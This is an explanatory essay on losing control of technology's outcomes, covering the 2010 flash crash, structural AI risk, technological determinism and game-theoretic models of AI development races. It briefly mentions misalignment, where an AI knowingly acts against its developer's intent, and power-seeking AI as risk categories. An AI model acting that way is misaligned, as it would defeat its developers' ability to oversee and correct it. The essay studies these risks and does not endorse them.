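# Controlling a powerful technology without controlling the incentives it creates

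## What it means to control a technology but not its effects

People control a technology when it does what its operators intend. They control its outcomes when the people affected, acting together, could have chosen or changed the overall result. Controlling the technology often leads to control of the outcome, as when a driver whose brakes work usually gets home. But when many people use a technology together or in competition, the result depends on how all their uses combine, and the technology may also change which actions benefit each of them. Engineers could therefore build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that follow instructions exactly and still have no control over what rival companies, armies and governments feel pressure to tell those systems to do.

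The flash crash in the US stock market on 6 May 2010 is a small example. At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report, which says the fund's selling program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period, according to the report's figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. These trades counted as volume, and the fund's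 program sold more as volume rose, as Rooney (2010) explained in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*.

The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 within four minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and soon after 3:00 most prices were back near where they had started. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), one of the two regulators behind the report, concluded that there was "no one culprit" and also blamed skittish markets and bad economic news from Europe.

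At least one trader did break the law, though. Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, later admitted to "spoofing" that day, which means placing large orders he intended to cancel, to give a false picture of supply. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book before he cancelled them, just ahead of the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, rebuilt the order book millisecond by millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, because orders so far from the market price had almost no bearing on later prices. They found the regulators' original account consistent with the data. They also warned that analysts have no access to the specifications of the algorithms that traded that day, so it is an inference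 that every program worked as designed. The inference seems fair, since Sarao's software did what he wanted, and Kirilenko and colleagues, who had the records of every account, found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

The fund controlled its program throughout, but not the price that the program helped to set. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that fits this case. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and holds that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. In the paper's example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry after a great harvest. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues object that writers on AI usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain the AI system itself, then assume, without showing how, that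 people will also lose control of what they care about. Either loss can happen without the other. People might keep a reliable food supply without controlling every machine involved in it, or control every machine and still lose the food supply.

Regulators responded to the crash by changing the market rather than the programs. In June 2010, Rooney reported, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule that stops trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. People can therefore regain control of outcomes, at least for a kind of failure they have already seen. But the rule applied only to stocks, and Kirilenko and his co-authors, writing later for the LSE Business Review, point to a sudden swing in the market for US government bonds in October 2014.

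### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019, most discussion of AI's dangers divided them into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it unethically or maliciously. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out a great deal because both categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes. They proposed adding a third perspective, structure, meaning the incentives, rivalries, rules and dependencies within which people and organisations make choices. They used the railways of 1914 as an example. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped start and widen a war that many of them entered defensively. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but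 if this reading is right, the railways contributed to the war without malfunctioning or being misused.

Someone thinking about misuse wants to stop the malicious user, and someone thinking about accidents wants a more careful engineer. Both hope that changing one agent's behavior would prevent the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suspect that in many situations, replacing that agent would leave the risk about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set it off.

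AI and structure influence each other. AI can change people's incentives, even if they never use an AI system. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, that confidence would weaken, and in a crisis even a state with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to strike first. The fighting need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this scenario illustrative and leave open how plausible it is.

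Existing incentives also shape how people build AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. An anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, predicts similar behaviour on a larger scale, with market forces likely to push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable.

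AI companies have since started using the third heading. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, sets out Google DeepMind's approach and lists four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes, and structural risks. Much as in the avalanche example, structural risks are harms that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The paper leaves them out of scope because a developer can do little about problems that often need new norms or institutions.

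An obvious objection is that almost any harm can be called structural if one looks hard enough. The Space Shuttle *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX are standard examples of accidents, yet Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, find common structural mechanisms behind all three and see the same mechanisms in AI companies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on systems safety research, treats risk in general as dependent on how a system is put together. If that is right, little is left to classify as an accident. The phrase "structural risk" was also loose from the start. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) adopted it within months of its introduction and extended it to the broader impact of AI on society and its institutions.

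Another worry is that calling a harm "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, raised this in the discussion under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), observing that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. Krueger accepted the point but replied that if structure is left out, people conclude that developers just need to be more careful, when incentives are pushing them towards less caution.

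*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, gives the best answer to the complaint about vague edges. It treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk rather than as a category of risks, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other remedies. On this view, the Uber crash has a structural side to the extent that liability rules would have kept the brake on more reliably than a better engineer would. This seems right, and it still allows us to blame the engineers, who chose to switch the brake off. But anyone who adopts this view can no longer count structural harms and can only compare remedies case by case. One co-author later doubted that the sorting was worth the trouble, commenting that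 bad outcomes usually come from a mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives.

### Ways of ending up where nobody wants to be

Incentives can lead people to outcomes they don't want in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The broadest term is coordination failure, which means an outcome that is worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. For example, when the front rows at a concert stand up to see better, everyone behind them has to stand too, and the whole audience ends up less comfortable with the same view as before.

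In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. Two rival shops each gain by opening on Sundays whether or not the other opens, but they end up spreading six days' sales over seven. A stag hunt is more hopeful because each side prefers to cooperate, but only if it trusts the other to do so. Two friends will both happily get up at six to play tennis if each is sure the other will come.

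Trust is all the tennis players need. It does nothing for the shopkeepers, each of whom would open on Sunday even if certain that the other would stay shut, and who need something that changes the rewards, such as a law on trading hours. It can be hard to tell from outside which game rivals are playing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought his country would go down the path of autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Taken at face value, that is the preference of a player in a stag hunt. A government that wanted the weapons regardless would have every reason to say the same. (Mathematical models of AI races work out how much turns on the difference.)

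An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside the decision, as when a bar's late music pleases its owner and customers but keeps the neighbors awake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies. Their products can harm third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, so the companies have too little reason to spend on prevention. An externality need not be a coordination failure, because the people making the decision may be content with it, but the two can combine. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a developer for whom deploying a possibly dangerous system is rational, though bad in expectation for society. Like one emitter's carbon, that single decision may add little to the total danger. Competitors who see the developer take the risk may feel they have to take more risk too, which increases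 the pressure on the first developer.

Lock-in occurs when a technology has become too difficult to give up, whatever people now think of it. A family that has moved to a suburb without buses cannot give up its car, even if it has come to hate the traffic. People may have chosen the technology freely and even sensibly, but they gradually lose control of the outcome.

### What would count as evidence

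These ideas show how people could lose control of outcomes while keeping control of their machines, but not how often this happens. Technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both, offers a sweeping answer, but a single afternoon of stock market turmoil cannot show whether that answer is right. Chin and colleagues also mention the objection that people never had this kind of control and so cannot lose it. Useful evidence therefore has to come from cases where people made or wanted a definite choice and we can see whether it held.

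Holdouts, groups that decline a technology their rivals adopt, provide the most direct test. If rivals conquer them, undersell them or draw away their members until they give in, competition has overridden an actual choice. But a holdout that adopts the technology because it has come to like it has lost nothing. A fair count also has to include the holdouts that carried on unharmed.

Participants may also say that they do not want the result they are helping to produce. That points to a coordination failure if each would stop provided the others did. But such statements are easy to make, and a company that profits from a race has reasons to describe itself as trapped in it. The claim is more convincing when participants are willing to give something up for a collective stop, for instance by supporting a rule that binds them too. Even then, the evidence shows only that they are trapped for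 now.

A single case of lasting restraint is enough to refute the claim that competition always wins, though it is little evidence of how often restraint succeeds. The technology must have been within reach and offered a real advantage, since a country gives up nothing by declining a weapon that does not work. The restraint must also have lasted, because a pause of a few years is what one would expect if competition wins slowly.

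Agreements that changed behaviour are even stronger evidence, because they show people deliberately acting together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite two: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They say such efforts worked "at least for a while", and the United States left the missile treaty in 2002. It is hard to work out what the parties to any agreement would have done without it, because governments readily promise to do what they had already planned. An agreement is the strongest evidence when its members gave up something profitable and let others check that they had.

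## The argument that technology follows its own logic, and its critics

Technological determinism often combines two claims, that technology develops by its own logic and that it shapes society, though a person can believe either without the other. Karl Marx made the second claim when he wrote that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits this remark with starting the modern debate. The remark does not address the first claim, since it does not explain how the mills came to exist.

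Few scholars accept the label. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the railway and avalanche comparisons, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that when he began a doctorate at Cornell, his department called determinism a straw man that nobody serious defended. But several serious writers have defended parts of it, though they disagree about the cause.

### Four accounts of the cause

The French thinker Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* that existing techniques determine which ones come next. He used "technique" to mean any method of making a human activity more efficient, including office organisation and political propaganda as well as engines. People fitted waste-disposal units to their kitchen sinks to make housework easier, and the waste polluted the rivers. Towns then had to purify the water, and because the bacteria that break down waste need oxygen, engineers had to work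 out how to get oxygen into a river. Ellul expected techniques to multiply faster as they accumulated, because they also combine with each other, and he thought no civilisation would turn back unless it collapsed.

On this account, people carry out the process without directing it. Anyone with up-to-date training can make the next discovery, so it matters little who does. Ellul expected people to end up as a "recording device" that notes the effects of techniques on one another. He also rejected the hope that better people would put technique to better uses, writing that technicians who had a moral conversion would at best stop being good technicians.

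The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes a conference where scholars discussed this argument. The Jesuit priest Walter Ong agreed with much of it but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster", and Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, found the idea of technique too broad. Piel's complaint seems more damaging, because Ellul's claim is about techniques as a whole. He allows that people may govern any single one, so examples of technologies that people have stopped can't count against him. The story about the sinks also has a gap, since somebody bought each disposal unit and a town could have banned them. Ellul needs to explain why nobody does, but his reason, that technique does not tolerate moral judgement, mostly restates the problem.

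In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that production technology advances along a single route, so that no society can reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without passing through the age of electricity. He attributed this sequence to the limits of what people know and what their workshops can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but only as an expensive toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton wanted an engine that produced power economically, but they struggled to fit the piston to its cylinder. A steam-engine industry could not develop until metalworkers could cast large cylinders accurately and there was enough capital to support many specialised trades. As evidence, Heilbroner pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead,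 and that scientists are willing to forecast its general course decades in advance. He admitted that he knew of no empirical studies and was offering only a plausible case.

Ellul thought nobody could predict, even a short time ahead, where the next invention would appear. The broad order of inventions could still be fixed even if the next step is not. Dafoe gives an example from AI. Researchers had long known how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network little by little to reduce its errors, but the method had little effect at first because computing cost too much. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment with it. The breakthrough could hardly have come much earlier and probably would not have come much later.

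Even if inventions come in a fixed order, no society has to follow it, and Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop production technology. He also defended a weakened version of Marx's claim about society. A steam-mill needs workers who come to the factory and keep the machine's hours, and it needs managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union had much the same machines and called itself socialist, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager". Claims of this kind are hard to establish. Marx and the historian Lynn White, for example, cannot both be right about the main cause of feudalism. White, as Hughes (1991) recounts in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, credited it to the stirrup, which changed how armies fought and put landed warriors at the top of society.

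Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, rejected determinism. He objected to histories in which engineers invent things in a sealed world and then release them to have a "social impact", and he wanted scholars to study machines together with the firms, laws and politics around them. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) attributes a power system's development to social pulls and constraints as well as to what the science allows. But large systems acquire what Hughes called momentum. People have put money, skill and whole careers into them, which makes them hard to redirect. Lock-in comes about in this way, as people's own earlier investment narrows their later options. Hughes found, for example, that the inventor Elmer Sperry could rarely persuade an established manufacturer to drop a product in which it had invested heavily, and often had to set up a new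 organisation to make his inventions.

Dafoe thinks people often overstate technological momentum. He doubts that heavier early investment in electric cars or solar power would have put the world on a different path, because a technology's costs and benefits usually matter more than who backed it first. If momentum is strong, people hoping to steer a new technology have most reason to fight over the early choices, but if Dafoe is right, many of those choices have little lasting effect.

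The political theorist Langdon Winner thought people lose control of technology largely because they don't pay attention. *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism* (Hess, 2015) quotes his phrase that we "willingly sleepwalk" through changes to the conditions of everyday life. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner accepted that determinists are wrong to treat technology as the only cause of change, or as something that arrives from outside society. But he wanted to keep their underlying observation that people keep adjusting their ends to suit their means.

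Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (*Daedalus*, 1980) sorts technologies by how much freedom they leave. Some have flexible designs, while others are tied to a particular form of politics. His clearest example is the atom bomb, because any state that owns one, democratic or not, needs a rigid chain of command to control it. Advocates of solar power make a weaker claim, that it suits a decentralised democracy without requiring one. Winner thought that many large systems clearly suit central control, but that it is much harder to show they require it. Railway companies built the first big managerial hierarchies in American business, but supporters of worker self-management could point to assembly teams in Swedish car plants as an alternative. In practice people tend to overlook the difference between suiting central control and requiring it, and they dismiss calls for more democracy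 at work as impractical.

### The constructivist reply

By the 1980s many historians and sociologists had adopted social constructivism, the view that people's interests, ideas and choices determine what a technology becomes. *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that Hughes joined the sociologists Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch in urging scholars to think of invention and design as "socially constructed", meaning that institutions, politics and culture shape them and are shaped by them in turn. Dafoe disagrees with the constructivists about a lot but gives a fair account of what they found by looking closely. They saw people with ideologies and interests, competing visions and many dead ends, but no technology dictating the outcome. The developers of the bicycle and the aeroplane did not know at the outset what the finished product would look like.

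Efficiency cannot explain some choices of technology. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II added moulding machines to his reaper factory in Chicago for about $500,000. By Winner's account, the machines made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run. But unskilled workers could operate them, and McCormick wanted to get rid of the skilled men, who had organised a union. The machines had destroyed the union by the time he abandoned them three years later. Winner also describes work by the historian David Noble on two ways of automating machine tools. The two methods used similar parts, but the choice between them affected how much power managers and workers had on the shop floor.

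The supposed effects of a technology can occur without it. Engineers used to say that the typewriter brought women into office work. Heilbroner quotes the reply that Japan also had women office workers, although typewriters played almost no part in bringing that about.

Some of the evidence against determinism can also be read another way. Hughes admired a study by the economic historian Louis Hunter, who showed that steamboats on the Mississippi differed in technical detail from those in eastern waters. Hughes thought that anyone who read it could hardly believe in a single best way to build anything. That seems right, but Hunter traced the differences to the rivers. A boat-builder who has to suit the local water is not obviously freer than one who has to copy a universal design. Designs can vary because people choose differently or because they face different constraints, and a case study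 has to show which.

Constructivists also object that determinism gives people an excuse. Executives who believe a technology is coming anyway can use that belief to justify building it, a complaint critics now make about AI. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, treats determinism as a barrier to democratic control. He describes it as a "governing mentality", a set of half-examined assumptions that shapes what people think politics can do. If technology advances by itself and makes people better off, the government's job is to help citizens adapt, and asking whether they want the technology seems pointless. His main example is American farming in the mid-20th century, when politicians and companies used the new word "agribusiness" to make centralised industrial farming sound like the next stage of progress, and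 farm policy moved towards corporate subsidies with little thought for the drawbacks. Believing in determinism also helps make it true, because a society that gives up steering technology ends up adapting to it.

Dotson sees a similar effect in the newer slogan "permissionless innovation", which means that companies may try anything unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Supporters admit that the consequences are uncertain, but they trust people to adjust. Hess agrees with much of this but doubts that beliefs are the main cause. He argues that slogans like these gained ground because large corporations and wealthy donors put concerted effort into think tanks, public relations firms and media outlets. Opponents will therefore need allies with power of their own, such as unions and small businesses, as well as better arguments.

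Neither writer shows that determinism is false. Dotson does argue against its crudest form. If everything possible had to happen, no promising technology would ever have failed, but many have. This counts against Ellul, who wrote that people produce and accept whatever technique is able to produce, but not against Heilbroner. Dafoe responds to the worry that determinism gives people an excuse by arguing that those who want to change history need an accurate picture of what is possible, or they will spend their effort on changes that the system fully counteracts. That is true, but the worry still has some force, since believing that something is inevitable can help bring it about.

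### Competition as the missing cause

Dafoe took up the subject to explain long-run trends. Germany and Japan rebounded within a decade of the Second World War and returned to their earlier path of growth. The density of transistors on computer chips grew so regularly that people could predict it years ahead. Archaeologists tend to find simpler societies the deeper they dig. Few people would have chosen all of these trends, since the typical person's health and welfare probably fell between the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

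Several of the ideas that Dafoe groups under determinism don't explain why change would run in the same direction for centuries. He uses "technological politics" for cases where people build their aims into things, as Napoleon III's planners did when they cut broad boulevards through Paris to make uprisings easier to put down. Momentum keeps a system going once it exists. Unintended consequences, which Winner stressed, push societies in different directions at different times.

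Dafoe also noticed that scholars' conclusions depended on how closely they looked. Those who study particular inventors and firms mostly find choice, and those who study centuries mostly find constraint. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some have found that wind makes ripples, others that rocks make splashes, and an eccentric colleague reports that the water is highest whenever the Moon is overhead. The others should not dismiss the Moon theory just because nobody can yet explain how the Moon moves water, though its defender owes them a mechanism. Both groups of scholars could likewise be right at their own scale, but the comparison does not show that they are, because a method can also produce the pattern it finds. For example, a historian who compares only the societies that survived will see a steadier progression than the people living at the time did.

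Dafoe proposes competition as the mechanism. Opponents of determinism often say that a new technology only opens a door, and he replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His theory, which he published in 2015 under the name military–economic adaptationism, does not require technology to have a will. When a technology makes a new way of living or working possible, most groups may ignore it or use it however they like. But once one group uses it to gain wealth or military strength, competitive pressure eventually forces the others to adopt it too or lose resources to those who have.

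Winner's essay gives a small example, the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for very large farms, and it cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the total crop grew substantially. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot, and two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Growers could decline the machine, but they still had to compete with those who used it. States can face similar pressure, because a state that declines a technology its rivals adopt may be conquered, much as a farm may go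 bankrupt.

Dafoe places this pressure at several levels. Two people deciding what to build mainly follow their own ideas and tastes. If they want to spread a new kind of art everywhere, they will need money and will have to avoid provoking too many other groups. A whole way of life has to sustain itself economically in competition with others. Military competition is the next level up, since even a society that enjoys centuries of peace has usually met a hostile neighbour eventually. In his thesis, Dafoe put the environment at the top, because a society may outfight and outproduce its rivals and still ruin the land it depends on. The higher levels limit what can last at the lower ones without determining what anyone does on a given day, which would explain why historians who study day-to-day events don't notice them.

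One difficulty is that wars are rare, and most people who adopt a technology have not recently lost one. Dafoe answers with "vicarious selection", a term he takes from a historian of aircraft design, which means acting on expected competition before it arrives. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel rather than building one aeroplane after another to see which ones crash. A general staff that studies a neighbour's new gun, or a firm that models a competitor's prices, is doing much the same.

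### Testing the argument

Vicarious selection lets the theory apply even though wars are rare, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any decision to adopt a technology could be a response to some rival that somebody had in mind. Dafoe concedes that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness could explain such decisions equally well, and he calls this a methodological challenge. One test would be to see what people do when the rival goes away. They should relax if they were responding to competition, and carry on if they believed in greatness for its own sake. People may also misjudge the threat. A government that arms itself against a weapon its enemy never built has in a sense responded to competition, but nothing outside its own planning forced it to.

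Selection determines the outcome only if it works faster than circumstances change. Among the tomato growers it took about a decade. It works more slowly on states, which are fewer than farms and fail less often. Tokugawa Japan gave up firearms for some two hundred years before foreign warships forced a change of course. Competition can be said to have won over the whole period, but the rulers' choice held for several generations, which for most political purposes counts as control. The theory is strongest in markets with many similar competitors and thin margins, and in places where people expect war soon.

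Competition also seems to fix broad features and leave many details open. It acts on a design only through the design's effects on cost or power, so when two machine tools perform about equally well, managers and workers can still fight over which to install. Similarly, Heilbroner was sure that a computer society would have technicians and bureaucrats, but he could not say whether it would be run for capitalists or commissars, a difference that would matter greatly to the people living in it. A technology that loses the competition can also have lasting effects. McCormick's moulding machines were inferior and lasted only three years, but the union was still gone afterwards.

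Critics have long accused theories of selection of being circular. If "fit" just means whatever survived, then "the fit survive" is true by definition and explains nothing. Dafoe can avoid this where advantage can be measured separately from survival, such as by the cost of a ton of tomatoes or the range of a gun, and where somebody could have used that measure to predict who would lose. Economic competition is further complicated because laws and public money help decide what counts as an advantage. A public university developed the tomato harvester. The central electricity grid reached American farms with the help of government subsidy, and Spreng and Weinberg, writing in the same issue of *Daedalus* as Winner, concede that farmers might have paid much more without it. Competition did select these technologies, but under rules that people had written and could have written differently,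 which is much less true of war.

A more modest objection is that the idea may be true but not very useful. The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks some version of Darwinian selection quite likely operates on societies, but denies that social scientists must therefore make large changes to how they work. A historian who knows what the harvester cost, who could borrow the money and who paid for the research has already explained most of what happened to the growers, and may gain little by adding the word "selection". Dafoe's version does, however, add a prediction about where refusal should fail and where it should last.

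### Where people should have room to choose

If pressure from rivals forces societies to adopt technologies, they should have more freedom to choose when rivalry is weak. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and does not set its housing policy to avoid a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that this may loosen the constraint, but added that claims about falling behind an adversary still move politicians. Societies should also have more freedom when a technology brings only a small advantage, because they can then bear the loss from refusing it, as Britain did when it kept its local power systems until the Second World War. Protection from attack should also help. Wiblin suggested that Japan could hold out for so long because it was an island, and that a country on the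 Asian steppe could not have done the same.

These conditions can disappear, and sometimes the technology itself removes them. The sea protected Japan until other countries had steamships. A small advantage may grow as engineers improve the machine, and a group that could once refuse the technology without serious harm may be unable to twenty years later. A holdout's success today is therefore weak evidence that it will last, unless whatever protects it is also likely to last.

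A common authority can deal with the rivalry directly, as a law on trading hours does for rival shops, but only if it covers all the competitors who matter. Lawyers for California farmworkers sued the university to stop it spending public money on machines like the harvester. If they had won, growers in the state would still have faced any competitors who got such machines elsewhere. Heilbroner thought determinism had become a serious problem only in societies that had unleashed technical change while their means of guiding it were still rudimentary. He expected it to remain a serious problem until the public had far more control over technology than it did in 1967.

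Where none of these conditions holds, people may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car so that it was ready when cars spread. Others have suggested developing vaccines ahead of the diseases they prevent, or making solar power cheap enough to displace fossil fuels sooner. This approach is compatible with competition because nobody has to give up an advantage. Dafoe thinks it is very important but is pessimistic about how often it can succeed. Someone has to find two workable routes, foresee where each leads, and push for the better one when others would not have done so anyway. He points out that a person who could reliably spot even one workable route could build a great business on it.

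## Mathematical models of AI races

Competitors have a reason to hurry, but the risk of a disaster that would harm them all is a reason to slow down. An invented game shows when each reason is stronger. Two firms are developing a powerful AI system, and each chooses to be Careful or Fast. If no disaster happens, the winner gets a prize of 10. If one does, neither firm gets the prize and each loses D. Each firm has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice, but if only one is Fast, it has a 90% chance. The risk of disaster is zero if both are Careful, 10% if one is Fast and 15% if both are.

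If both firms are Careful, each can expect 5. A Fast firm with a Careful rival has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 90% chance of winning, which together are worth 8.1. It also has a 10% chance of losing D, so it can expect 8.1 − 0.1D, and its rival can expect 0.9 − 0.1D. If both are Fast, each can expect 4.25 − 0.15D.

| Cost of a disaster (D) | Careful, rival Careful | Fast, rival Careful | Careful, rival Fast | Fast, rival Fast |
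|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6.1 | −1.1 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 5 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −3.25 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.1 | −7.1 | −7.75 |

If its rival is Careful, a firm gains by being Fast when 8.1 − 0.1D is more than 5, or D is below 31. If its rival is Fast, it gains by being Fast when 4.25 − 0.15D is more than 0.9 − 0.1D, or D is below 67. When D is below 31, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms go Fast whatever they expect of each other and each gets less than the 5 it would get if both were Careful. When D is between 31 and 67, the game is a stag hunt, because each firm does best by matching its rival. When D is above 67, each firm is Careful whatever the other does.

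The remedy depends on which game the firms are playing. At D = 20, they are like the shops that open on Sundays, and a fine of 2.5 for being Fast would be enough to keep both Careful. At D = 50, they are like the tennis players and need only some confidence that the other will be Careful. A firm should be Careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be is at least 31%. At D = 35, that threshold is 80%. When D is above 67, the firms need neither fines nor trust, provided they have judged the danger correctly.

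D includes only the firm's own losses, which cannot exceed everything it has, so a disaster that was ruinous for the public could still leave the firms in a prisoner's dilemma. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may also disagree about which game its developers are playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

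### Skill, safety and enmity

Real developers have more than two options, and they may not know how strong their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal publication 2016) presents a model with both features. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by lowering its safety level when μ is small.

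A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and his co-authors thought in 2013 that real teams were close to this position, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to the rival's by e, so it gains εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so it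 loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they choose complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the formula gives a 50% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity between the two teams would eliminate the risk, while having five teams at full enmity would raise it to 80%. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that teams could lower enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging. People have little control over μ, which depends mostly on the technology, though they could favour lines of research in which neglecting safety gives a team little advantage.

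In the model, surprisingly, a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that learns it is weak knows it can hardly win without reducing safety, and if its rival is weak too, a team with low safety will win. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is. If the leader's safety exceeds its lead divided by e, the runner-up gains by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. A narrow lead therefore results in low safety, even when both teams are very capable.

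There are exceptions. When μ and enmity are both low, teams that know every team's strength can be safer than teams that know only their own. And if each team knows only its own strength and μ is high, adding teams lowers the risk, because the teams are then less likely to all be weak.

This does not mean that AI companies should hide what they are doing. Each team in the model sets its safety level once and cannot react to others. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that the model therefore does not address monitoring rivals or coordinating over time. Teams learn how strong their rivals are, not whether those rivals have kept a promise to slow down. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but it could have a reason to stop if it learned that the rival had stopped.

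### More firms, more resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also conclude that more competitors make a race more dangerous. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe.

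The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

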